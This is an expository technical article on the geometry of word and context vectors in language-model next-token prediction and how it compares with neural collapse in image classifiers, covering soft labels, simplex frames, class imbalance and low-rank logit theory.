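# The geometry of word and concept representations in next-token prediction, and its relation to neural collapse

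## Next-token prediction as classification: words, contexts and their vectors

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This process gives every token, and every stretch of text, a vector, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. Researchers study the geometry of these vectors, meaning their lengths and the angles between them, because it is one of the few places where they can measure the regularities a model has learned.

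Training on next tokens could place the vectors for "dog", "trout" and "rose" equally far apart, or it could place the two animals closer together. Networks that sort images into classes tend towards neural collapse, a late-training state in which all examples of a class share one vector and the class vectors are equally far apart. If next-token training follows that pattern, "dog" will be no nearer to "trout" than to "rose". But linguists have held since the 1950s that words of similar meaning occur in similar contexts, so a network trained only on contexts might place the animals closer together.

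### From a text to a probability

The vocabulary is the fixed list of V tokens that a model can output, and a context is the text that precedes the token to be predicted. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, write the last step of the prediction with two ingredients. One is a matrix W with V rows of d numbers each. The row $w_z$ that belongs to token z is its word vector, also known as its unembedding. The other is the context vector h(x), again d numbers, which the rest of the network computes from the context x. The inner product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up) is the logit, the score of token z in context x. A function called softmax then turns the V logits into probabilities:

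$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_z \cdot h(x))}{\sum_{v} \exp(w_v \cdot h(x))}$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with only four possible next words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, 7.49, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

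Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was, usually the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "all", the loss is 0.81; if it is "that", the loss is 2.51. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes W and the rest of the network in small steps that lower the average loss. The loss has no term for meaning or for the distance between two word vectors.

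### One class per token

An image classifier works in the same way. It computes a vector from a photograph, takes the inner product with each label's vector, applies softmax and is trained with the same loss. Next-token prediction is classification with a context as the input instead of a photograph, the next token as the label, and one class per token. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and treated the task as classification among the 29,233 tokens that occur in it.

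The analogy lets researchers apply the theory of image classifiers to language, but it is loose. Wu and Papyan list four conditions of the classical theory that language does not meet.

To begin with, there are far too many classes. The classical arrangement needs about as many dimensions as classes. ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, has a thousand classes; GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens in 2019, and vocabularies have grown since. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, collected the sizes of W for 23 model families, among them these:

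| Model | Vocabulary (V) | Vector width (d) | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 | 7,168 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 202,048 | 5,120 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | 97 |

The classes also vary widely in size, whereas the classical theory assumes they are equal. In TinyStories, a token has about 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Most language models also pass over their text only a few times, but neural collapse appears when a classifier keeps training long after it has stopped making errors.

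The remaining difference is that a context can have several correct continuations. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma. Training cannot remove the error on the other quarter, because the context is identical. This difference probably matters most for "dog" and "trout", because two different contexts can share some of their correct continuations, so the training targets contain some information about which contexts are alike.

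### One-hot and soft labels

For any single position in a text the target is one-hot: probability 1 on the token that came next, 0 on all others. But some contexts occur more than once. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" might follow. Suppose the training data contain this context ten times, five times with "doctor", three times with "lawyer" and twice with "mother". The network computes the same context vector every time, hence the same probabilities q, and its average loss over the ten occurrences is

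$$-\big(0.5 \log q(\text{doctor}) + 0.3 \log q(\text{lawyer}) + 0.2 \log q(\text{mother})\big).$$

This equals the loss for a single example with the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The ten one-hot targets for this context are therefore equivalent to one soft label, a target that spreads probability over several tokens. The three tokens with nonzero probability in the soft label form the context's support set, which excludes "run" and "and".

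The loss above is smallest when q equals the soft label, where it is 1.03, the entropy of the label. A context that occurs only once, such as a sentence about a lighthouse keeper's daughter who asked for a "telescope", has a one-hot label and a support set with one member, so its loss can fall towards 0.

The loss never reaches its lower bound, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The loss on the "telescope" sentence keeps shrinking as long as the gap between the logit of "telescope" and all the others keeps growing. Thrampoulidis shows that the same happens with soft labels, because tokens outside the support set should have a probability of exactly zero. Without regularization, the weights therefore grow without limit as training continues. This is why theoretical results in this area are mostly about the directions of vectors and seldom about their final lengths.

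Thrampoulidis called a corpus with nothing but one-hot labels "essentially improbable". Two years later, *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) started from a seemingly opposite premise, that most of the supervision in modern training is one-hot because long contexts almost never recur. These can both be true because a model makes a prediction at every position of a training text. The first few words of a text often have duplicates elsewhere, but the first thousand almost never do. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{47}$ possible contexts of ten tokens. Only a tiny fraction are sensible English, but that is still far more than any corpus could repeat.

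The proportion matters because soft labels offer a simple explanation for semantic geometry. In the 2026 paper's example, "skyscrapers", "beaches" and "restaurants" can all follow "San Francisco is famous for its", while "sun" does not. Another context with the same followers needs high logits for the same words, and the easiest way to get them is a similar context vector. One-hot labels for different words are all equally different from each other. A context followed only by "trout" has a target as different from that of a "dog" context as from that of a "rose" context, so if the animal contexts still end up close together, something other than the labels must be the cause.

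### Cosines, Gram matrices and singular values

To compare an arrangement of vectors with a prediction one needs numbers that describe it. A very small model is enough to show how they work. It has two words, "dog" and "rose", and two contexts adapted from the toy sentences of Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*: "The organism that hunts in groups is the" and "The organism that grows roots is the". Let the word vectors be (2, 1) for "dog" and (1, 2) for "rose", and the context vectors (1, 0) for hunting and (0, 1) for roots. The logits are then:

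| | hunts in groups | grows roots |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 |
| rose | 1 | 2 |

Softmax gives the right word a probability of 0.73 in each context.

The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they are opposite. For "dog" and "rose" it is 4/5, or 0.8. The Gram matrix collects the inner products of all pairs in a set of vectors. For the two words it is

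$$WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with squared lengths on the diagonal and the inner product of "dog" and "rose" off it. From these entries one can recover every length and every angle. The only thing missing is how the whole arrangement is turned in space (or mirrored), and that makes no difference to the model, since turning word vectors and context vectors together leaves all logits as they were. With the context vectors as the columns of a matrix H, their Gram matrix is $H^\top H$.

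The origin from which one measures word vectors is arbitrary, so a raw cosine between two of them means little until one fixes the origin, usually at the average word vector. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so, as Kadav and colleagues note, subtracting the same vector from every word vector changes no prediction. In the example, subtracting the average word vector, (1.5, 1.5), turns "dog" into (0.5, -0.5) and "rose" into (-0.5, 0.5). The probabilities are still 0.73 and 0.27, but the cosine falls from 0.8, which looks like strong similarity, to -1.

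The cosine of -1 follows from centring alone, because two vectors measured from their midpoint always point in opposite directions. Centred cosines can reflect structure only when there are at least three words. If the vectors for "dog", "trout" and "rose" have equal lengths and are equally far apart, all three centred cosines are -0.5. If they are at (1, 0.5), (1, -0.5) and (-2, 0), which also average to zero, the cosine of "dog" and "trout" is 0.6 and that of either animal with "rose" is -0.89. These two sets of cosines are what we would measure under the two answers to the opening question.

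The singular value decomposition, or SVD, does a different job. It splits a table into a sum of layers, each made of one pattern over the rows, one pattern over the columns and a strength called the singular value. The logit table above splits into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \cdot \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

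The layer of strength 3 raises the scores of both words equally in both contexts, so softmax cancels it. Only the layer of strength 1 affects the predictions. Its row pattern is positive for "dog" and negative for "rose", and its column pattern is positive for hunting and negative for roots, so this one layer sorts both the words and the contexts into animals and plants. Subtracting each column's mean from the table removes the layer of strength 3 and leaves the other unchanged. Zhao and Thrampoulidis apply the same decomposition, after the same subtraction, to a table of which words ever follow which contexts. In their toy data, the strongest layer separates "dog" and "shark" from "apple" and "tulip".

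### Which vector belongs to "rose"?

The phrase "the vector for rose" can mean different things. The word vector is a row of W, a fixed set of learned numbers with one row per token. A context vector represents a stretch of text, and the network computes a new one for each stretch. In "she gave him a red rose", the network predicts "rose" from the context vector it computes at "red".

Between the two stands a statistical object, the class mean. To get it, one collects all the places in a corpus where the next token is c and averages the context vectors found there. In Wu and Papyan's notation, with $N_c$ such places,

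$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{x \,\to\, c} h(x).$$

Researchers compute class means from the model's context vectors; the model itself does not use them. A class mean can combine unrelated contexts. "She gave him a red" and "Last year the price of bread" both lead to "rose", so the class mean of "rose" lies between the vectors for contexts about flowers and those for contexts about prices. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured the spread of context vectors around such means in 14 models, for tokens with at least 50 occurrences. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79 to 91 percent of the total variance in 13 of the models and 69 percent in the other, GPT-2 XL, so a class mean is a poor description of any one context.

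In a fully collapsed image classifier, the distinction hardly matters, because every example sits at its class mean, which points the same way as the label's row of W. In a language model, that agreement has to be tested. Until it is, evidence that word vectors cluster by meaning is not evidence that class means do, or vice versa.

All these vectors are at the end of the network. A transformer, the usual architecture, processes text in a stack of layers. *Transformers*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, explains that the prediction starts from the last layer's output at the last token. Wu and Papyan take their vectors from the top layer, while Abrahao uses the layer numbered L - 1 in a network of L layers.

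A model also has an input embedding, a table of vectors that turns each token of the text into numbers the first layer can process. Many models use the same matrix for input and output, which is called weight tying. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 do so, whereas DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 keep separate tables. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs and found that a tied matrix resembles the output table of a comparable untied model more than that model's input table, because the training signal from the output side dominates early in training. A theory of word vectors derived from the prediction step therefore has a fair chance of describing the single table in Gemma 3, but it doesn't directly apply to the input table in DeepSeek-V3.

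## Neural collapse and the simplex it predicts

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers long past the point where they labelled practically all their training images correctly. They combined three network designs with seven datasets and a range of learning rates, gave every class the same number of images, and made 300 to 350 passes over each dataset. In the late phase of training, the loss kept falling and the last-layer vectors moved towards the same arrangement in network after network.

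Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse and described it with four properties. Let $h$ be the last-layer vector of an image, $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the overall mean, and $w_c$ the row of $W$ for class $c$. We call $w_c$ the class vector; when the classes are tokens, it is the word vector.

1. The vectors of a class shrink onto their class mean: $h - \mu_c \to 0$ for every training image of class c.
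2. Measured from $\mu_G$, the K class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two.
3. Each class vector $w_c$ comes to point the same way as $\mu_c - \mu_G$, with one scale factor for all classes.
4. The class with the largest logit is the class whose mean lies nearest to h.

The fourth property follows from the others. When h and the class means are measured from the overall mean, the squared distance between h and a class mean is $\|h\|^2 + \|\mu_c\|^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu_c$. If all class means have the same length, the nearest one has the largest inner product with h, and by the third property its class also has the largest logit.

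Accuracy on new images improved during the same phase, but collapse does not guarantee it. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, trained the same network with three different optimisation algorithms. All three runs reached neural collapse, but their test accuracies differed notably.

### From a triangle to a simplex

With three classes, the class means are the corners of an equilateral triangle centered at the origin, for example (0, 1), (0.87, -0.5) and (-0.87, -0.5). The cosine between any two is -1/2. Four classes form a regular tetrahedron, with cosines of -1/3. The general shape is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, and K classes need K - 1 dimensions to form one.

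The value $-1/(K-1)$ is the lowest cosine that K equally spaced vectors can have. Take K unit vectors with the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$, which cannot be negative, so c is at least $-1/(K-1)$. It reaches that value exactly when the vectors add up to zero. Their Gram matrix is then

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\left(I - \frac1K \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

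where I is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is a K-by-K table of ones. For a thousand classes the cosine is about -0.001, so the vectors are almost perpendicular.

By the same calculation, as Abrahao points out, any set of $K$ centred vectors of equal length has an *average* cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, whatever its shape. The corners of a square, for example, have four cosines of 0 and two of -1, which average to -1/3, as they do for a tetrahedron. Evidence for a simplex therefore has to come from the spread of the cosines. Papyan and colleagues found that the angles between pairs became more alike as training went on.

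### Why balanced labels lead to the simplex

Nobody can solve the training problem of a real deep network on paper. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, replaced it with a much simpler one. Their unconstrained features model leaves out every layer below W and treats each h as a list of free numbers, which training adjusts directly. The excuse for this is that a large network can produce almost any last-layer vectors that lower the loss. With the vectors h as the columns of H, the problem is

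$$\min_{W,H}\; \mathcal{L}(WH) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|W\|^2 + \|H\|^2\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

Most published proofs find a lower bound on the loss and check which vectors reach it. For balanced classes, a shorter proof uses the logits, Z = WH. With K classes and one example each, Z is a K-by-K table with the correct logits on its diagonal.

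1. Many pairs W and H give the same Z. The smallest possible value of $\frac12(\|W\|^2 + \|H\|^2)$ among them is the sum of the singular values of Z, an identity that Zhu and colleagues also use. So one can forget about W and H for the moment and look for the Z that minimises the loss plus λ times this sum. That problem is convex, which means that averaging several equally good tables never gives a worse one.
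2. Renaming the classes reorders the rows and columns of Z in the same way. It changes neither the loss nor the singular values, because every class has the same number of examples. Averaging the best Z over all possible renamings therefore gives a table that is just as good. It has a single value a along the diagonal and a single value b everywhere else.
3. Softmax depends only on the difference α = a - b. Shifting all entries by the same amount leaves the loss alone, and the sum of the singular values is smallest when every column adds up to zero. This gives $Z = \alpha\,(I - \frac1K \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top)$.
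4. The cheapest way to split Z back into W and H shares each singular value equally between them. Since $I - \frac1K \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ equals its own square, $WW^\top$ and $H^\top H$ both come out equal to Z.

For "dog", "trout" and "rose", the table is

$$Z = \frac{\alpha}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the Gram matrix of the class vectors, so each vector has squared length 2α/3 and each pair has inner product -α/3, hence a cosine of -1/2. It is also the table of logits, so each $w_c$ has an inner product of 2α/3 with its own h. This equals the product of their lengths, so the two vectors coincide. With several examples per class, once W is fixed, the h for each example in a class solves the same minimisation problem. The problem has only one solution, so all examples in the class have the same h. Weight decay sets the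 scale α but does not affect the shape, unless it is so strong that every vector shrinks to zero.

This argument shows that the simplex is optimal but not that training finds it. Zhu and colleagues proved that every global minimum is a simplex if the classes are balanced and d is at least K. For d greater than K, they also proved that the loss has no other local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. They conjectured the same for d = K, and *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) treats that case. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) limits the sum of the squared lengths instead of using weight decay, and obtains the simplex with only K - 1 dimensions. If the limit on the vectors h applies to some other power of their entries, collapse no longer follows.

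This derivation uses only the labels, not the inputs. Swapping the names "trout" and "rose" leaves the problem unchanged, so its solution cannot place "dog" closer to one than to the other. Zhao and colleagues observed in 2026 that the unconstrained features model ignores the structure of the inputs by design.

Two experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that this indifference persists when the network is included. In the first, they gave random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks wide enough to memorise these labels still collapsed, so photographs with nothing in common ended up with the same vector. In the second, they fixed W as a simplex before training. The networks were as accurate as those with a trained W, even though their class vectors contained no information about which classes are alike.

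### Four conditions that language breaks

Language meets none of Wu and Papyan's four conditions for neural collapse, and each of them supports a particular part of the theory.

| Condition | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| At most d + 1 classes | A simplex of K vectors fills K - 1 dimensions |
| Classes of equal size | Renaming the classes must not change the loss |
| Clean labels | Each input has one correct class |
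| Training far past zero error | The vectors approach their final directions slowly |

Qwen3.5-4B has 2,560 dimensions, so it could fit at most 2,561 of its 248,320 tokens into a simplex, or about 1%. Image classifiers usually have more dimensions than classes. According to Zhu and colleagues, a typical network has 512 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

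The last condition is hard to meet even in theory. Without weight decay, the known guarantee is that the distance to the final arrangement shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the distance requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

When labels are not one-hot, similar labels can produce similar vectors. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that contexts with similar sets of next words get increasingly aligned vectors. Separate theories cover class imbalance and a shortage of dimensions, but they keep the one-hot labels.

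### When some classes are rare

Fang and colleagues studied a model with frequent and rare classes, where each frequent class has R times as many examples as each rare one. In their numerical solutions, the class vectors of the rare classes turned towards each other as R grew and became identical beyond a finite threshold. They call this minority collapse. They also proved a slightly weaker result: if d is at least K and the number of classes of each kind is fixed, the differences between the rare class vectors vanish as R goes to infinity.

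This happens because the lengths of the vectors are limited. Frequent classes contribute most of the loss, so the lowest-loss solution uses the available length to separate those classes. A network in this state gives all rare classes the same probability, whatever the input. Fang and colleagues looked for the effect in real networks by removing most of the images of some classes from two standard datasets. They found it, and in the case they compared most closely, the threshold almost exactly matched the model's prediction.

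Two rare classes become similar here just because both are rare. If "dog" were frequent and "trout" and "rose" were rare, "trout" would end up close to "rose".

*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) shows that as weight decay approaches zero, training favours the smallest vectors that give every correct logit a lead of at least 1 over all the others. It proves that when classes come in two sizes and d is at least K - 1, the optimal logits are the same as for balanced data, with 1 - 1/K for the correct class and -1/K for every other. The paper calls the resulting geometry SELI, for simplex-encoded-labels interpolation.

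The class vectors change even though the logits do not. The logit table Z now has one column per example, so a frequent class fills many identical columns. The Gram matrix of the class vectors is the matrix square root of $ZZ^\top$, in which those repeated columns carry more weight. Their example has four classes, two of them with ten times as many examples as the others. The formulas then give these values:

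| | Balanced | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of two frequent classes | -0.33 | -0.46 |
| Cosine of a frequent and a rare class | -0.33 | -0.38 |
| Cosine of two rare classes | -0.33 | 0.08 |
| Length of a frequent class vector relative to a rare one | 1 | 1.41 |

The lengths of the vectors h follow the reverse order, with rare classes having the longer vectors. Class vectors and class means also no longer point in the same direction, so the third property of neural collapse fails, though the first still holds.

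How much of this would carry over to a vocabulary? If half the classes are rare, the cosine between two rare class vectors is

$$\frac{s-2}{K+s-2}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{R+1}{2}}.$$

As R goes to infinity, the cosine between rare class vectors tends to 1, which is minority collapse. But K, the number of classes, is in the denominator, so with K = 50,000 and R = 10,000 the cosine is only about 0.001. The frequent class vectors are then ten times as long as the rare ones. The theorem does not strictly apply to a language model, which has too few dimensions, but the formula suggests that with very light weight decay, imbalance greatly changes the lengths of word vectors and barely changes their angles.

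The two theories make different predictions about rare classes because they assume different amounts of weight decay. When classes are balanced, any amount of weight decay gives a simplex. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that when classes are imbalanced, the exact SELI geometry appears only in the limit as weight decay approaches zero, and minority collapse at a finite R requires weight decay above a certain level. In their experiments with a ResNet-18 on three imbalanced image datasets, the vectors came closer to SELI than to the simplex, but the fit got worse as the imbalance grew.

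### When classes outnumber dimensions

If K is greater than d + 1, equal angles of the required size are impossible, and one has to say what "as far apart as possible" should mean instead. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, derived an answer for vectors of length 1. They divide all logits by a number called the temperature and let it go to zero, after which only the most endangered prediction matters for the loss. The best class vectors are then those that solve

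$$\max_{W}\; \min_{k}\; \text{dist}\big(w_k,\ \text{conv}\{w_j : j \neq k\}\big).$$

Here conv{...} is the convex hull of the other class vectors, the set of all their weighted averages. This distance is the right measure because it equals the largest margin that any h of length 1 can give class k over the highest-scoring other class. Jiang and colleagues call a solution a softmax code.

For up to d + 1 classes, the softmax code is the simplex. In two dimensions it is a regular polygon for any number of classes. For more than d + 1 and up to 2d classes, the vectors can lie on the positive and negative coordinate axes, so that each pair is either perpendicular or opposite. For more than 2d classes there is no general formula, but the number of dimensions needed for a given separation grows only roughly as the logarithm of K, the number of classes, so a model can keep many more classes apart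 than it has dimensions.

The other properties of neural collapse hold under certain conditions. All examples of a class share one vector, except possibly in classes with more room around them than the most tightly packed classes. Class means match class vectors if the softmax code also maximises the smallest distance between any two vectors. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that it always does, and prove this for d = 2 and for K up to d + 1.

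Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with 100 image classes and a last layer of only 10 dimensions, and at low temperatures its vectors came close to a softmax code. Wu and Papyan object that such an experiment gets more classes than dimensions by shrinking the network, whereas language has a large and unbalanced vocabulary to begin with. Jiang and colleagues also found that networks with ordinary weight decay instead of the constraint on vector lengths do not space their vectors equally when there are many classes.

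Softmax codes can also appear when the space has more than enough dimensions for a simplex. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) extended the unconstrained features model by placing L weight matrices between the free vectors and the logits, where L = 1 is the original model. They assumed balanced classes, d at least K and no weight decay. The simplex is still a local optimum but no longer the best solution when L = 2 and there are at least six classes, or when L ≥ 3 and there are at least four.

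The reason is that the simplex uses too many directions. Suppose that each matrix has a total size of 1. A simplex spreads this over K - 1 directions, so each singular value is small, and multiplying the matrices makes it smaller still. The resulting logits have a size of $(K-1)^{-L/2}$. A solution with only r equally strong directions gets $r^{-L/2}$. For ten classes and L = 4 that is 1/81 for the simplex against 1/4 for r = 2. The flatter solution separates the classes less well by angle, but its logits are about twenty times as large for the same weights, and this lowers the loss. In the limit of infinite depth, Garrod and colleagues proved that the best arrangement has all K class means evenly spaced around a circle. (The proof compares only symmetric solutions, with collapsed classes and vectors of equal length.)

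Width counteracts the effect of depth. In a very wide network, random starting weights push the logits towards the simplex at the beginning of training, and the logits may stay near it. In experiments with image classifiers, making the stack of final layers deeper lowered the number of directions in use, and making it wider generally raised it. Most of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues found the simplex have skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. Garrod and colleagues suspect that these connections help preserve the simplex. Transformers also have them, so it is unclear how strong the effect of depth would be in a language model.

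### Which classes become neighbours

All pairs of corners in a simplex are equally far apart, so it makes no difference which class gets which corner. In a softmax code with K greater than d + 1, some pairs are closer than others, so the assignment can matter. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with a two-dimensional last layer on four classes: cat, dog, automobile and truck. The best arrangement is a square, and there are three ways to assign the classes to its corners, depending on which class is opposite the cat.

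In all five training runs, the cat and the dog ended up on adjacent corners. The unconstrained features model cannot explain this, because renaming the classes leaves its loss unchanged, which makes all three assignments equally good. The preference must come from the images and the network that processes them, which the model leaves out. Placing the cat and the dog on adjacent corners also gave higher test accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the class vectors in advance, the network reached 89.95 percent with the cat opposite the dog, and 91.90 and 92.13 percent with the other two assignments.

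With too few dimensions, the geometry can thus reflect similarity again, though not very well in this small example. Each corner of a square has two equally close neighbours, so the cat is as close to one of the vehicles as it is to the dog.

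## How shared next words change the geometry

One-hot labels lead to the simplex, but soft labels can overlap. In a theory Zhao and colleagues developed in 2024, the vectors' final directions depend on which words ever follow which contexts, regardless of how often, and words that share contexts can end up close together.

### When the context vectors are fixed

Thrampoulidis had first solved a simpler problem, in which the context vectors stay fixed and training changes only W. The loss can then approach its lower bound, the entropy of the soft labels, if two conditions hold:

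- Some W gives every two words in a support set the right difference in logits, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "doctor" has probability 0.5 and "mother" 0.2, the difference is log 2.5, or 0.92.
- Some W gives all words in a support set the same logit, and every other word a logit that is lower by at least 1.

Adding a large multiple of the second matrix to the first doesn't change the differences within each support set, but it pushes the probability of every word outside the set towards zero. Both matrices exist if the context vectors are linearly independent and there are more dimensions than distinct contexts.

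Thrampoulidis proved that gradient descent ends up with such a sum. One part of W converges to fixed values that set the probabilities, while the other grows without limit in the direction of the smallest matrix that meets the second condition. In a two-dimensional illustration with three contexts and five words, one word follows only context A, and its vector ends up almost parallel to A's. Each of the other words follows two contexts, and its vector lies between the vectors of those contexts.

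So a word's vector depends on the contexts it follows, but this result takes the arrangement of those contexts as given. It also requires very many dimensions, because even a hundred children's stories contain about 100,000 distinct six-token contexts.

### Logits in two parts

Zhao and colleagues removed both restrictions by letting training choose the context vectors as well. Their starting point is the unconstrained features model of the image classifiers, now with soft labels:

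$$\min_{W,H}\; -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j \sum_{z} p_{jz} \log q_{jz} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|W\|^2 + \|H\|^2\right).$$

Here m is the number of distinct contexts, $\pi_j$ is the share of the training data with context j, $p_{jz}$ is the soft label, and $q_{jz}$ is the probability softmax computes from the logits. As with image classifiers, one can replace W and H by the logit table L = WH, and the penalty by λ times the sum of the singular values of L. The new problem is convex if d is at least V, because then WH can equal any logit table.

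Zhao and colleagues then let λ go to zero, as a stand-in for endless training without weight decay. They proved that the logits approach the form

$$L \approx F + \rho\, G, \qquad \rho \to \infty.$$

Within each support set, the entries of the finite part F are the log probabilities minus their average over that set. All other entries of F are zero. The growing part G depends only on the support sets. It has the smallest sum of singular values among all tables that give the words in each support set equal logits and every other word a logit at least 1 lower.

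Suppose the vocabulary is "dog", "trout", "rose" and "oak", and there are two contexts. "In the yard we saw a" continues with "dog" 80 percent of the time and "trout" 20 percent. For "In the river we saw a" the percentages are the other way round. The logits are then:

| | dog | trout | rose | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yard | ρ/2 + 0.69 | ρ/2 - 0.69 | -ρ/2 | -ρ/2 |
| river | ρ/2 - 0.69 | ρ/2 + 0.69 | -ρ/2 | -ρ/2 |

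"Dog" is four times as likely as "trout" in the yard at every value of ρ. As ρ increases from 1 to 10, the probability of "rose" falls to about 0.00002, and the cosine between the two rows rises from 0.02 to 0.98.

Training grows the logits along G because, for a given limit on the sum of singular values, this direction maximizes the smallest lead that any support set has over the other words. Call that lead ρ. Once the probabilities within the support sets are right, the loss exceeds its lower bound only because some probability goes to words outside them, and along G that probability shrinks like $e^{-\rho}$. In any other direction, some support set's lead is smaller by a fraction δ, so the outside probability shrinks only like $e^{-(1-\delta)\rho}$, which is worse once the limit is large enough. A direction with unequal logits inside a support set is worse still, because growing the logits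 along it would distort the probabilities there.

When the context vectors are fixed, the growing part minimises the sum of the squared entries of W. When the context vectors are also free to vary, it minimises the sum of the singular values of the logits, which favours low-rank logit matrices. This bias toward low rank is why words and contexts with overlapping patterns get overlapping vectors.

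### From logits to vectors

The singular value decomposition writes G as $U\Sigma V^\top$, with the word patterns in the columns of U, the context patterns in the columns of V and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. As λ goes to zero, the vectors grow without limit, but their directions converge to those of

$$W = U\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad H = \Sigma^{1/2}V^\top,$$

apart from a rotation that they share. The Gram matrices are therefore proportional to $U\Sigma U^\top$ for the words and $V\Sigma V^\top$ for the contexts. Nothing in them refers to probabilities.

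If two contexts have the same support set, their context vectors collapse to a single direction, which Zhao and colleagues call subspace collapse. The proof resembles the renaming argument for the simplex. Swapping the two columns of G violates no condition and leaves the singular values unchanged, and by convexity the average of the original and swapped tables is at least as good as either. So there is a best table in which the two columns are equal, and the corresponding context vectors point in the same direction. The yard and river contexts therefore share a direction, even though one usually leads to "dog" and the other to "trout". Their probabilities stay distinct because very long vectors can keep a fixed difference in logits even when the angle between them is tiny.

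In an image classifier, the representations of examples with the same label collapse together, while in next-token prediction this happens to contexts with the same *set* of possible next tokens. Zhao and colleagues raise this point against Wu and Papyan, who had grouped contexts by the token that comes next. Complete collapse by next token would not minimise the loss, because a context that allows both "dog" and "trout" would need two different representations at once.

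### The data-sparsity matrix as a stand-in

Finding G exactly means solving a large optimisation problem, which is too expensive for a big vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues propose a shortcut. Let S be the table with a 1 wherever a token ever follows a context and a 0 elsewhere, and subtract each column's mean. The result is the data-sparsity matrix $\tilde S$. If a context has k words in its support set, the entries in its column are

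$$\tilde S_{zj} = \begin{cases} 1 - k/V & \text{if } z \text{ follows context } j, \\ -k/V & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This table always satisfies the conditions on G, with a lead of exactly 1 everywhere. But another table might have a larger lead in some places and still have a smaller sum of singular values, so we need a proof that $\tilde S$ has the smallest sum.

Zhao and colleagues prove that $\tilde S$ equals G for perfectly symmetric data, in which every possible set of k words is the support set of exactly one context. An earlier proof covers one-hot labels with classes of two sizes, the setting of the SELI geometry. For other data, Zhao and colleagues offer a test. Replacing every nonzero singular value of $\tilde S$ with 1 gives the table $UV^\top$, and if every entry of this table outside the support sets is negative, then $\tilde S$ equals G.

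When the test fails, $\tilde S$ is only a proxy for G. The 2024 paper gives a small set of support sets where a numerical solver found a G that differed from $\tilde S$, though the two tables looked much alike. The same was true of a dataset drawn from TinyStories. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the geometry is nearly the same in general. A year later, Zhao and Thrampoulidis still described the match as proven only in symmetric cases.

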